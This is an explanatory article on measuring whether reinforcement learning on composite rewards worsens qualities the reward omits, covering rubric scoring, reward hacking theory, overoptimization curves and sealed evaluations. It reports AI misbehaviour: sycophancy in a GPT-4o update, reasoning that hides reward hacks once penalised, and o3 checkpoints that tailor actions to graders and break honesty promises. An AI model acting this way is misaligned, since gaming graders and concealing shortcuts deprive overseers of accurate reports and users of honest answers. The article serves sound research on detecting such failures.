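# How to measure whether training on a composite reward worsens the qualities it leaves out

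## Composite rewards and the qualities they leave out

After a language model has learned to predict text, its developers train it further to follow instructions, solve problems and write useful answers. Much of this post-training is reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers, a scoring procedure gives each one a rating, called the reward, and an algorithm adjusts the model to make answers like the higher-rated ones more probable. Developers often use a composite reward, which is the sum of several scores, such as the share of software tests that a program passes, the share of a checklist that an answer meets, and the grade that another model gives the answer.

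A composite reward covers only what its parts measure. It often leaves out other qualities people care about, such as whether an answer is short enough to use or whether a remark made in passing is true. Training can worsen these unchecked qualities while the reward rises, and the reward curve alone won't show the decline.

### The training loop

Researchers call the model in training the policy because it is a rule that gives each possible answer to a prompt a probability. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes one round of training for the ChatGPT models. The company gives the model a prompt, collects its responses, rates them with a set of reward signals, and updates the model to make higher-rated responses more likely and lower-rated ones less likely.

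In a typical setup, *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) sampled 16 answers per prompt from Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, scored them with GPT-4o-mini, and used the scores to update Qwen with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). GRPO subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward and usually divides the result by the group's standard deviation. Answers that score above the average become more likely, and those below it become less likely. A reward of 0.9 therefore raises an answer's probability if the group's average is lower than 0.9 and reduces it if the average is higher.

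### Verifiable rewards, rubrics and judges

Developers can use a verifiable reward when a program can check the result, for example by running code against a test suite or comparing a final number with the known answer. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) lists training on such rewards as the newest of the main post-training methods. These rewards suit mathematics and programming, but not a question about a feverish baby, where a good answer has to get many things right at once and no script can check whether it does.

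For such questions developers write a rubric, a list of weighted criteria that usually belongs to a single prompt. A second language model, the training judge, reads the answer and marks each criterion as met or not met. (Some papers call it the training verifier.) In the standard form, which Gunjal and colleagues call explicit aggregation, the rubric score is a normalised weighted sum:

r(x, y) = Σ wⱼ cⱼ(x, y) / Σ wⱼ

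Here x is the prompt, y the answer, wⱼ the weight of criterion j, and cⱼ equals 1 if the judge marks the criterion as met and 0 if not. An answer that meets criteria with weights 1.0 and 0.3 and misses one with weight 0.7 scores 1.3 / 2.0 = 0.65. The rubrics in that study had 7 to 20 items, and each item's label set its weight: 1.0 for "essential", 0.7 for "important", 0.3 for "optional", and 0.9 for a pitfall the answer should avoid. A verifiable reward is a rubric with one criterion, checked by a program instead of a judge.

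Papers differ in how they score undesirable behaviour, so a 0.6 in one paper may not mean the same as a 0.6 in another. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, give credit for each negative criterion that an answer avoids and divide by the sum of the absolute values of all weights. The score therefore always lies between 0 and 1, and an empty answer can score above 0. Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues (2026), in *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough*, instead subtract the weight of each bad behaviour and divide by the positive weights alone, so the best possible score is 1, but a bad enough answer scores below 0.

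Plesner and colleagues also distinguish three kinds of judge. The oracle is a perfect judge, which does not exist. Reference judges are strong models that grade answers only for evaluation. The training judge, often a cheaper model, supplies the reward, so the policy adapts only to its scores.

Published composite rewards mix these ingredients in various proportions. *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026), which trains models to research and write long reports, uses 0.5 × rubric score + 0.2 × format + 0.2 × citation quality + 0.1 × search behaviour. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) combines a judge's rubric marks with rule-based checks, weighted nine to one. *Reward Hacking Mitigation using Verifiable Composite Rewards* (Bin Tarek and Beheshti, 2025) starts from a correctness score on medical multiple-choice questions and subtracts two penalties, one for giving the answer away without reasoning and one for ignoring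 the required layout. *V-Rubrics* (2026), which covers questions about images, uses α × answer check + (1 − α) × rubric score, with α between 0 and 1. Its judge receives the answer and the criterion but not the image, so a misdescribed detail goes unpenalised unless a criterion mentions it.

### A worked example

The following case is invented. A user asks for a short program and an explanation of it. The reward is

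0.7 × tests passed + 0.3 × rubric score

Answer A passes all the tests and scores 0.6 on the rubric, so its reward is 0.7 + 0.18 = 0.88. Answer B also passes all the tests and scores 0.9 on the rubric, so its reward is 0.7 + 0.27 = 0.97. But B is three times as long as A, and its explanation contains two false statements about how the program behaves. Neither the tests nor the rubric checks length or whether those statements are true.

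Training raises the probability of B. In a group of just these two answers, the average reward is 0.925, with A 0.045 below it and B 0.045 above. Dividing these differences by the standard deviation, also 0.045, gives −1 and +1, so the small gap produces as strong an update as a large one would. The test component has a weight of 0.7 but doesn't affect the update, because both answers pass and the term cancels. On prompts that the policy already solves, what it learns therefore depends on the smaller and softer part of the reward.

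### How the reward goes wrong

Suppose people who read both answers prefer A, but the reward ranks B higher. This could happen for several reasons, and each requires its own measurement.

The judge may have misapplied a criterion. For example, the rubric might require the answer to state the running time and justify it, and a judge might mark this as met even though B only states it. Mahmoud and colleagues call this verifier failure, and they found that the most common type was giving credit for a criterion with two requirements when the answer meets only one. A better judge with the same rubric would catch the error.

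The rubric may have omitted a quality. In the invented example, the rubric doesn't cover false statements or length, so even a flawless judge would still give B its 0.9. Mahmoud and colleagues treat such omissions separately, as a limitation of rubric design. They found that strong judges applying the rubric could favour the trained policy while judges without the rubric favoured the original model.

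Omitting a quality from a reward need not do harm. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to the owner. If the reward counts only the attic and the bedroom, no cleaning plan can score strictly higher than another on the reward and be worth strictly less to the owner. If the reward counts only the attic, cleaning the attic alone scores 1 and cleaning the other two rooms scores 0, even though the owner values the first plan at 1 and the second at 2. Roughly, an omission is safe when the omitted items together matter no more than the least important item included. Few rubrics for open-ended answers could meet this condition if they left out a quality like truthfulness, which surely matters more than the least important item on a list of twenty.

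Finally, the reward may measure the right qualities but combine them badly. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) use the term misweighting for a training reward that includes the same qualities as the true reward but gives them different relative importance. Suppose the designers of the invented reward add a check for false statements and deduct 0.02 for each. B drops to 0.93 and still beats A. Only a deduction above 0.045 per statement would reverse the order, so with the smaller deduction, training continues to erode accuracy even though the reward now measures it. The effect of misweighting varies from case to case. In a traffic simulation, Pan and colleagues found that too small a penalty on lane changes led to worse results on the true reward, while too small a penalty on acceleration did not.

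A criterion's nominal weight is also a poor guide to its actual influence on the reward. When a judge gives graded scores, the gap between good and bad answers is wider on some criteria than on others. Fan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking*, define a criterion's gain as the average score of answers that satisfy it minus the average score of answers that do not, and show that its effective weight is the nominal weight times this gain. If the averages are 0.9 and 0.1 on one criterion and 0.6 and 0.4 on another, equal nominal weights give the first four times the influence of the second. Equalising the gains to correct this made the rankings worse when they tried it with true labels. On one dataset the share of answer groups in perfect order fell from 75.3% to 70.3%, partly because dividing by a small gain magnifies the noise in that criterion.

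Another weakness of a weighted sum is that easy criteria can make up for hard ones. In a medical rubric, correctly deciding to send the patient to hospital may earn the same score as reminding them to drink water. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) trained the small model Qwen3-4B on such sums. Its rubric score on a medical benchmark rose from 26.6 to 32.1, while its score on physician-written criteria not used in training fell from 54.1 to 26.0. The researchers then grouped the training criteria, without rewording them, so that a group counted only if every item in it was met. This recovered about a third of the loss, so the way the criteria were added up accounts for part of the damage in this case, but much of it has other causes.

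OpenAI appears to have had a weighting problem in a released product. Its April 2025 update to GPT-4o added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and the model became markedly sycophantic. OpenAI's early assessment was that the update's changes had together weakened the primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. Because the update combined several changes, the episode does not isolate the effect of the weights. It does show how such a failure can reach users, since the routine evaluations looked good and none of the pre-release evaluations tracked sycophancy.

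### Proxy, gold and distance

The proxy score is the score that training optimises. The gold score is whatever a study treats as the truth, and the proxy-gold gap is the difference between the two scores on the same answers and the same scale. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, gave these terms their present use. Their gold score came from a large reward model, which is a model trained to predict which of two answers a person would prefer, and their proxies were smaller models trained on its outputs. In other studies the gold score comes from a panel of reference judges or from people. A gold score is not guaranteed to be accurate. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, used a large reward model for the gold score but chose not to train a policy on it directly, because they found that enough training could exploit it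 too.

Reward hacking means gaining reward in ways that don't serve, or that harm, the reward's intended purpose. Skalse and colleagues defined a related idea precisely. They call a proxy and a true reward hackable if, for some pair of policies, the proxy ranks one strictly higher and the true reward ranks the other strictly higher. They proved that when policies may choose at random among their options, as language models ordinarily do, and all such policies are allowed, any two rewards are hackable unless they rank all policies alike or one of them is constant. So harmful ways to raise an imperfect reward practically always exist, and measurement is needed to tell whether a particular training run has found one.

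Researchers usually measure how far training has gone by the KL divergence from the starting policy. To calculate it, they sample answers from the trained policy, divide each answer's probability under that policy by its probability under the starting policy, and average the natural logarithm of the ratio. The result is in nats. Zero means that the policy hasn't changed; at 2 nats, a typical answer from the trained policy is about seven times as probable as it was before training. Sampling 16 answers and keeping the one with the highest proxy score, without any training, gives a divergence of ln 16 − 15/16, or about 1.8 nats. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, let the policy seek as much proxy reward as it can within a fixed limit on the divergence. The divergence doesn't measure damage, though. Gao and colleagues point out that some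 changes raise it without moving either score, and that reinforcement learning raises it far more than picking the best of several samples does.

### Three meanings of "worse"

Claims that training made a quality worse can rest on three different comparisons. Imagine a policy that scored 60 for factual accuracy before training.

If accuracy ends at 50, it has fallen below its level before training. Laidlaw and colleagues base their definition of reward hacking on this comparison. They argue that a definition needs some threshold, since mediocre results alone prove little. They consider the starting policy the natural threshold because a developer whose model does worse after training could have skipped the training. When they trained a language model on a proxy without restraint, its gold score fell from 16.4 to 9.2.

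Accuracy can fall from its peak and still be higher than at the start of training, as when it starts below 65, rises to 70, and then drops to 65. The decline after the peak is overoptimization, which Aouad and colleagues describe as the regime in which more proxy reward strictly lowers true reward. In one medical training run by Mahmoud and colleagues, the score on an outside benchmark peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450.

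Accuracy may also rise steadily, but only to 65 when the reward implied 80. The reward has then overstated the progress, but nothing has deteriorated. Gao and colleagues interpret the proxy-gold gap this way, as the shortfall between predicted and actual reward, and noise alone can produce it. Suppose the proxy equals the gold score plus an independent error, and the gold score and the error are normally distributed with the same variance. Selecting answers for a high proxy score then selects for positive errors as much as for quality, so on average the gold score rises by only half as much as the proxy. Because the gold score still rises as the proxy does, a widening gap by itself is not evidence of decline.

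Whether a model appears better or worse can depend on which model it is compared with. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* also trained a policy using regrouped criteria and new clauses that void a group's credit after a serious failure. On the physicians' criteria, that policy scored 36.8, which is 10.8 points above the policy from standard rubric training and 17.3 points below the model with no rubric training.

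## Why an outside measure is needed, and how to choose one before training

All of these comparisons need scores for the quality in question from both before and after training. If no part of the reward measures accuracy, the training logs will contain no accuracy scores. Theoretical work gives reasons to doubt that a quality nobody penalises will stay the same, or that a decline would show up in the reward, so a developer may not be able to do without these scores.

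### Why omitted qualities tend to decline

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models a person who cares about several attributes of the world and a machine whose objective includes only some of them. Its example is a system that ranks content for a website. The designer values the sum of four attributes: advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Well-being is extremely hard to measure and diversity is costly to measure, so the designer puts only revenue and engagement into the objective. Space on the page and users' attention are finite, so the model limits the sum of the squares of the four attributes to at most 100.

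Suppose the site starts with invented values of 1 each for revenue and engagement and 7 each for diversity and well-being. The squares add up to 100, so the site is at its limit, and the total value is 16. As the system shifts space towards revenue and engagement, the total value first rises to 20, when all four attributes are at 5. The objective, which counts only revenue and engagement, rises from 2 to 10 over the same period. If no attribute can fall below 0, the objective peaks at about 14.1, with revenue and engagement at about 7.07 each and diversity and well-being at 0. The total value is then also about 14.1, which is lower than at the start, although the objective has risen throughout.

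Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proved that if the optimisation settles on a final state, every omitted attribute ends at its lowest possible value. If an omitted attribute were above its minimum, the machine could lower it a little, use the freed resources to raise an attribute in the objective, and score higher, so the optimisation would not have settled. They also proved, roughly, that full optimisation drives total value below any given level if pushing the world far enough in any direction leads to an impossible or undesirable state, and if an omitted attribute can fall far enough.

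The theorems rest on strong assumptions: more of each attribute must always be better, the attributes must compete for limited resources, the objective must stay fixed, and the machine must keep going until the objective can rise no further. Language-model training fits these only loosely. An answer has limited room and its reader has limited patience, so rubric items do compete with brevity. But early in training, a policy may be well short of any such limit and able to improve its accuracy and its rubric score together. Developers also usually stop long before the reward reaches its maximum. So the theorems don't imply that a particular run will do harm, but they do explain how an omitted quality can improve and then decline under the same reward. This makes a check early in the run a poor guide to the quality at the end.

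The same model includes two remedies. The first is for the machine to leave every omitted attribute unchanged, if it can, so that each gain in the objective is a real gain. The second is for the person to inspect the state of the world at regular intervals and rewrite the objective around whatever now matters most. In practice, someone would have to know the state of the omitted attributes to apply the second remedy or to confirm that the first was working.

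### How correct answers become rarer as the reward rises

Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, analysed the simplest verifiable reward, in which a program accepts an answer and gives a reward of 1, or rejects it and gives 0. They divide the accepted answers into correct ones and hacks, which pass the check but fail the task, such as code that passes the available tests but breaks on other inputs.

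Two numbers then describe the state of training. The acceptance rate, p, is the share of all answers that the program accepts, which equals the average reward. The hacked share, q, is the share of accepted answers that are hacks. Of all answers, p × (1 − q) are correct and p × q are hacks. In the invented case below, the acceptance rate rises from 60% to 80% while the hacked share rises from 10% to 40%.

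| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted answers (the reward) | 60% | 80% |
| Hacked share of accepted answers | 10% | 40% |
| Correct answers | 54% | 48% |
| Hacks | 6% | 32% |

The reward has improved by 20 points, but the policy solves fewer problems than before. A rise in the hacked share would not have caused this by itself. If the share had risen only to 30%, correct answers would have gone up slightly, to 56%. In this example, correct answers fall below their starting level only when the hacked share exceeds 32.5%.

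Moya and colleagues express the general condition in rates of change. Over some stretch of training the reward rises while correctness falls if and only if, at some moment,

p × (rate of increase of q) > (1 − q) × (rate of increase of p)

The left side is the correct answers lost as accepted answers shift towards hacks, and the right side is those gained as acceptance rises. If p and q change steadily in the example, p is 0.70 and q is 0.25 halfway through the run. Over the full run, q rises by 0.3 and p by 0.2. The left side is then 0.70 × 0.3 = 0.21 and the right side is 0.75 × 0.2 = 0.15, so correct answers are already declining at that point.

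The hacked share can increase for two reasons. Hacks contribute to each update in proportion to their share of accepted answers, so the more a policy already hacks, the more strongly training reinforces hacking. The changes that make correct answers more likely than rejected ones may also increase the likelihood of hacks even more, though they can instead reduce it. In a simulation with a simple policy, correctness rose throughout when hacks began as 10% of accepted answers, rose and then fell when they began as 30%, and fell throughout when they began as half.

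The researchers also trained a language model, Qwen2-0.5B, to replace a sequence of digits according to given rules. The verifier checked only the last two digits. Each prompt included a hint with the wrong beginning and the right ending, so copying the hint earned the reward. After 20 rounds of GRPO, the verifier accepted 99.4% of answers to test prompts, but only 2.2% were correct. The researchers had planted the hint and taught the model to hack the reward beforehand, so this result shows how far the verifier's acceptance rate can diverge from the true accuracy, but not how often it does in ordinary training.

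### Why the training record cannot settle the matter

Moya and colleagues proved that even the full training record is not enough to determine whether training worsens the qualities the reward leaves out. That record contains every prompt, every answer, the score each answer received, and the policy's parameters, probabilities and gradients.

The argument compares two training runs that start from the same policy and use the same prompts, verifier and random choices. The runs differ only in what counts as correct, so that all the accepted answers are correct in the first run but some are hacks in the second. The verifier gives the same marks in both, so the first update is the same, the updated policies produce the same next answers, and the records stay identical to the end of training. An alarm that depends only on the record must therefore go off in both runs or in neither, so its rate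 of detecting hacks equals its rate of false alarms.

Knowing that some accepted answers are hacks does not help a monitor find them if it has only the record. Swapping the labels in any division of the accepted answers into correct ones and hacks leaves the record unchanged, but every verdict that was right becomes wrong. So for any accepted answer, the monitor is wrong at least half the time under one of the two labellings. For the same reason, no method that uses only the record can guarantee fewer hacks without losing correct answers.

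Many developers add a penalty on KL divergence to keep the policy close to where it started. Moya and colleagues show that the probability of hacks can differ from its starting value by at most the square root of half the divergence. This allows a change of up to 10 percentage points at 0.02 nats and up to 100 points at 2 nats, where the bound no longer limits anything. The bound is also the same whether the policy drifts towards correct answers or away from them.

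The analysis assumes that the verifier never changes and never rejects a correct answer. The growth condition also assumes smooth, exact updates, which real training only approximates. If the verifier rejects some correct answers, total correctness includes those answers too, so it can fall even while hacks become rarer. Detection gets no easier, because there are more possible explanations of correctness to distinguish. The argument also applies to a composite reward, because a fixed scoring procedure that ignores truthfulness gives an answer the same score whether its statements are true or false, which leaves the record the same either way.

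The proofs concern monitors with no information about correctness beyond the verifier's marks, but Moya and colleagues note that an evaluator's knowledge of the task's requirements can rule out some of the competing accounts. In the digit task, anyone who applies the rules to the whole sequence can see that a copied hint is wrong. A programmer who finds a function that only looks up the expected test outputs can see that it doesn't solve the problem. Both answers were in the logs, but recognising them as failures took a standard that the reward did not contain. Detectors that read training logs also depend on such standards. Checking a sample of answers for correctness supplies the missing information more directly, and Moya and colleagues also use these checks to correct the training.

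### Drawing up a coverage list

It is best to choose the outside standards before training, because someone who has already seen the trained policy's answers may unintentionally choose measures on which it does well.

The developer first lists the qualities that users need, without looking at the reward. Complaints about earlier models and experts' edits to answers are good sources. The developer then compares each quality with the parts of the reward and marks it as covered, partly covered or not covered. The examples below assume that the medical answers are rewarded by a rubric, the code by a test suite, and the prose by a judge's rating of style and relevance to the brief.

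| Task | What users need | Does the reward cover it? | Possible outside measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical answers | Advice to seek urgent care when necessary | Yes | Clinicians review a sample |
| Medical answers | No false claims about drugs or doses | Partly: only those the rubric names | Wrong claims per answer, checked against a drug reference |
| Medical answers | A length that a worried parent can use | No | Word count, and whether a lay reader can name the next step |
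| Code | Correct results on all valid inputs | Partly: only the tested ones | A second test suite by a different author |
| Code | An explanation that matches the program | No | False statements per explanation, counted by a programmer |
| Code | Changes that others can maintain | No | Whether a maintainer would accept the change |
| Prose | Relevance to the brief | Yes | Readers compare answers without knowing their source |
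| Prose | True factual claims | No | Errors in a fixed sample of claims |
| Prose | No padding | No | Share of sentences that an editor would cut |

The partly covered rows deserve as much attention as the uncovered ones, because a relevant test or rubric item can make a quality look safe. Covered qualities also need an occasional outside check, since the training judge may misapply their criteria.

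If the budget doesn't cover every row, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model suggests which to measure first. In that model, optimisation does the most harm when giving up a quality that users value highly allows large gains in the rewarded ones. Under a rubric with twenty items, brevity is an obvious candidate, because each further item an answer covers tends to add words.

A measure's starting value must also leave room for it to get worse. If the starting policy makes a factual error in nearly every answer, the share of answers with an error can hardly rise, so the number of errors per answer would be a better measure. Simple counts are easy to compute and hard to dispute, but they can improve for bad reasons. For example, word count can fall because answers have become useless, so it is informative only alongside a measure of completeness.

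### Recording the start and sealing the measures

Before training, the developer runs every measure on the starting policy, with the same prompts, judge versions and sampling settings that it will use later. Keeping the answers as well as the scores lets the developer go back and measure those answers for any new quality that someone thinks of halfway through the run.

The number of prompts determines how small a decline the measure can detect. With 50 prompts and an accuracy near 46%, the margin of error is about 14 percentage points, so a fall of 10 points could easily be chance. With 1,000 prompts, the margin is about 3 points. Deciding in advance how large a decline would count as harm prevents an argument once the results are in.

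Some material must then stay out of training altogether:

- Prompts, because the policy may learn particular answers to those it trains on.
- At least one judge, because a policy adapts to the habits and blind spots of whichever judge supplies its reward.
- Some criteria, because a new judge with the old rubric still can't see what the rubric leaves out.

Sealed material can leak in less obvious ways. A developer who tries ten sets of reward weights and keeps the one with the best outside score has mildly optimised against that score. Choosing among many checkpoints by that score has the same effect, as does using the reserved judge to help write the training rubrics. A sensible precaution is to split the sealed prompts into two sets, one to guide decisions during the project and one to use only once, at the end.

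### How the reading of an answer changes the score

A small experiment shows that an outside measure is useful but can easily mislead. The experimenter used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct on 100 grade-school math word problems from the GSM8K dataset. The prompt asked the model to reason step by step and to put its final number between two answer tags. In one run, the reward checked only whether the tags were present. Format compliance rose from 0.438 to 1.000, while accuracy fell from 0.228 to 0.025.

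Most of the damage was done by step 20, when compliance had reached about 0.97 and accuracy had fallen to 0.06. Once nearly every answer in a group earned the full reward, GRPO had no differences left to learn from, so nothing pushed accuracy back up.

Accuracy here depends on the extractor, the rule that picks the final number out of the model's text. The experimenter compared three extractors on the same 500 answers, using another model, Claude Haiku 4.5, to identify the final number in each answer. Based on Haiku's readings, 140 answers (28%) were correct.

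| Extractor | Wrong answers counted as correct | Correct answers missed | Resulting accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct number appears anywhere | 57 | 5 | 38.4% |
| Last number in the text | 5 | 12 | 26.6% |
| Number between the tags | 2 | 96 | 9.2% |

So one set of answers scores 38%, 27% or 9% depending on the rule. The tag rule misses so many correct answers because the untrained model often leaves out the tags. Its score can also rise when only the formatting improves and the mathematics doesn't. When the experimenter trained a policy with the tag rule as the reward, accuracy by that rule rose from 10.0% to 27.0%, but accuracy by the last-number rule rose only from 26.5% to 28.2%. Nearly all of the apparent gain came from the policy using the tags more often, in 89% of answers instead of 42%.

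The 20-point drop in the format-only run is less likely to be an extraction error, because the experimenter measured it with the last-number rule, the most accurate of the three, and the drop is much larger than that rule's error in the comparison. But the comparison seems to have used answers in the untrained model's style. An extractor may be less accurate on a trained policy's answers, so a careful evaluator rechecks it on a sample from the end of the run. The experiment also used only one random seed and a very small model.

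Sampling settings can distort the comparison just as much. Under the last-number rule, the untrained model scored about 0.265 when it sampled each word according to its probability and about 0.44 when it always chose the most probable word. A developer who measured the starting score with one setting and the final score with the other would report a change of about 17 points even without any training.

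### When a measure enters the reward

A decline can be addressed by adding the neglected quality to the reward, which worked in the same experiment. With a reward of 0.7 × accuracy + 0.3 × format, compliance rose from 0.390 to 0.838 and accuracy by the last-number rule rose from 0.258 to 0.325. But once a measure is part of the reward, it is no longer independent. Training then favors whatever satisfies the measure, so a good score alone no longer shows that the quality is there.

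Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it for signs that the model is taking a shortcut to the reward (reward hacking). The reasoning is an outside measure as long as no reward depends on it. In one small training run, which was not part of any production model, Google accidentally applied a penalty for shortcuts to the written reasoning. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), states that terms related to hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning over the course of training, while features of the solutions associated with hacking became 26% more frequent. The share of reward hacks that went unmentioned in the reasoning rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

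A developer who only counted the terms would have concluded that hacking had fallen by more than half. If the number of hacks grew in proportion to the features in the solutions, there were 126 hacks at the end for every 100 at the start, and the unmentioned ones rose from about 11 to 46. This estimate is rough because the features are an indirect sign of hacking.

Google also examined a comparable run in which the grader could not see the reasoning. Mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, which supports the explanation that the penalty suppressed them in the other run. Two runs are limited evidence, but the effect is to be expected, because a model can avoid the penalty as well by not mentioning a shortcut as by not taking it.

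A developer can keep the model's written reasoning useful as a measure by never letting a reward or penalty depend on it. That rule would be too strict for most other qualities. If answers have become less truthful, for example, adding a truthfulness check to the reward may well be the right fix. The developer then needs a new measure of truthfulness, with a different judge and different prompts, and needs to record the model's starting score on it before training resumes.

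### When the policy can recognise an evaluation

Sealing a measure keeps it from shaping the policy directly, but the policy could still detect at test time that it is being graded and adjust its answers accordingly.

In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) call this tendency reward-seeking and define it as the degree to which a model represents its grader and conditions its behaviour on what it believes the grader rewards. The grader can be a reward model in training, a judge in an evaluation or a monitor in use. Ordinary tests can't detect this tendency, because a reward-seeking model behaves the same as one that follows its developers' intentions whenever the grader rewards the intended behaviour.

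The researchers therefore fine-tuned two copies of a model on invented documents to give them opposite beliefs. In the first copy's documents, the grader rewarded finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty, while the second copy's documents reversed these preferences. Both copies then faced a coding task that they could finish only by breaking an explicit promise to be honest. For an earlier checkpoint of OpenAI's o3 model, the first copy broke the promise 40% of the time and the second 24%. For a late checkpoint, the figures were 87% and 9%, so the gap grew from 16 to 78 points as reinforcement learning went on.

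These checkpoints came from a capabilities-focused run with no safety training, so the figures don't describe the released o3. The strength of the trend also varied across evaluations. But a developer who follows a policy through training is measuring intermediate checkpoints like these, and if the policy grows more sensitive to the grader, an evaluation score could mean something different at the last checkpoint than at the first.

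A model's written reasoning gives only partial warning of reward-seeking. In tests designed to draw out this behavior, two o3 checkpoints discussed the grader in 30–32% of transcripts and took actions aimed at the grader in 39–42%. Højmark and colleagues also show transcripts in which a model treats the choice between a user's preference and the grader's as a test, and sides with the user because it expects graders to reward that. They selected these transcripts by hand, so we can't tell from them how often this happens.

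An evaluation of an unchecked quality should therefore look as much like ordinary use as possible. Real user requests are better than prompts that visibly set out criteria, and the model's working files shouldn't contain scoring instructions or grading scripts. In one of the o3 transcripts, the model added an irrelevant pattern to its code because a hidden grading script in its workspace checked for it. Developers can also run the same requests with and without signs of grading and compare the results. If answers contain fewer false statements when the signs are present, the evaluation is probably understating how many users will get. The comparison can miss the problem, though, because a policy may behave as if it is being graded even when nothing in the prompt suggests it.

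## Rehearsing on a task where the true score is known

Sealed measures show whether a real training run has harmed a quality, but a developer can't use them to predict how far a reward can rise before quality suffers. To learn that beforehand, the developer can rehearse on a task where every answer has a known true score, which lets them measure quality exactly at each point of the run.

Gao and colleagues introduced the standard form of this rehearsal in 2022. They took the gold score from a large reward model because measuring quality in fine steps with human raters would have required far more judgements than they could collect.

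### The synthetic-gold method

1. The researchers chose the gold model, a reward model with 6 billion (6B) parameters that OpenAI had trained on human preferences.
2. The starting policy wrote pairs of answers to the same prompts, and the gold model marked the higher-scoring answer of each pair as preferred. This produced 100,000 comparisons, of which the researchers kept a tenth for testing.
3. They trained proxy reward models on these comparisons. The proxies ranged from 3 million to 3 billion parameters and learned only which answer had won, not by how much.
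4. They optimised the policy against one proxy at a time. They used either reinforcement learning or best-of-n sampling, in which the policy writes n answers and the proxy picks one.
5. They scored the resulting answers with both the proxy and the gold model and plotted the two scores against the KL divergence from the starting policy.

For best-of-n, the formula ln n − (n − 1)/n gives the divergence; *Rent-Seeking Language Models* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2026) treats it as an upper bound. One pool of answers is enough for every value of n. Suppose the pool holds four answers and n is 2. The answer with the highest proxy score wins three of the six possible pairs, the second wins two and the third wins one. The expected gold score is therefore the average of these three answers' gold scores, with weights 3, 2 and 1.

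The curves are smooth only when they average over many prompts. Gao and colleagues give results for one riddle, "What is full of holes but still holds water?" Out of 10 answers, the one a small proxy scored highest was "A sponge", with a gold score of 0.48. Out of 100, it was a description of a tornado, with a much higher proxy score and a gold score of −0.34. Out of 30,000, it was an answer about potholes, and the gold score rose to 0.55.

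### Putting both scores on one scale

A reward model learns from differences between answers to the same prompt, so adding 5 to all its scores would change nothing. Gao and colleagues therefore subtracted the starting policy's average score from each model's scores, which makes both curves begin at 0. They also divided the gold scores by their standard deviation.

The proxies needed another correction because the labels recorded narrow and wide wins in the same way. If one answer's gold score is 0.4 higher than the other's, a person would choose it about 60% of the time under the usual model of preferences, but the choice is recorded as certain. A proxy trained on such labels can rank answers correctly while getting the size of the score differences wrong. The researchers therefore multiplied each proxy's scores by the constant that made them best match the gold model's probabilities on held-out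 comparisons.

Later studies use simpler conventions. Wang and colleagues express every score in standard deviations from the mean of one shared set of answers, which the policies wrote before reinforcement learning. Aouad and colleagues divide each proxy's scores by that proxy's own standard deviation. The convention changes the size of the proxy-gold gap but can't turn a rising gold curve into a falling one, so a peak in the gold curve is firmer evidence of harm than a gap of any particular size.

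### The fitted curves and their peaks

Gao and colleagues found that two short formulas describe the gold score well. Both use d, the square root of the KL divergence, because the divergence behaves like a squared distance:

Best-of-n: R = d × (a − b × d)

Reinforcement learning: R = d × (a − b × ln d)

R is the gain in gold score over the starting policy. The coefficient a describes how fast the score rises at first, and b describes how fast further optimisation erodes the gains. Each combination of proxy and method has its own a and b.

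The curve peaks where its slope is zero. For best-of-n the slope is a − 2bd, so the peak is at d = a/(2b). For reinforcement learning the slope is a − b ln d − b, so ln d = a/b − 1 and the peak is at d = exp(a/b − 1).

With invented coefficients of a = 1 and b = 0.25, the best-of-n curve peaks at d = 2, a divergence of 4 nats, which corresponds to choosing from about 147 answers. With invented coefficients of a = 1 and b = 0.5, the reinforcement learning curve peaks at d = e, or about 2.72, a divergence of 7.4 nats.

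| KL divergence (nats) | Gold gain, best-of-n | Gold gain, reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.75 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 1.00 | 1.31 |
| 7.4 | 0.87 | 1.36 |
| 16 | 0.00 | 1.23 |
| 54.6 | not reachable in practice | 0.00 |

With reinforcement learning, the gain stays within 10% of its maximum between 4 and 16 nats, so a run that ended at 16 nats would show a decline of only 0.13 from the peak, which a small evaluation could easily miss. By 54.6 nats, the whole gain is gone. Best-of-n loses its whole gain at 16 nats in this example, but reaching that point would take about 24 million answers per prompt.

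The peak's position is also very sensitive to b. If b is 0.4 instead of 0.5, the reinforcement learning peak moves from 7.4 to 20 nats. A developer who estimates b from the early part of a run could therefore be badly wrong about where to stop.

The researchers chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 answers per prompt, and it then accurately predicted the gold scores for up to 60,000. The reinforcement learning formula is less reliable near the start of training, where it implies an infinitely steep rise in the gold score. They found no satisfactory formula for the proxy score, so the curves can predict the gold score but not the gap between the two.

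### What moves the peak

Larger proxies did better. With the policy and the data held constant, *b* fell smoothly as the proxy grew. In reinforcement learning, the same value of the parameter *a* fitted all proxy sizes, so a larger proxy mainly delayed the decline and raised the peak.

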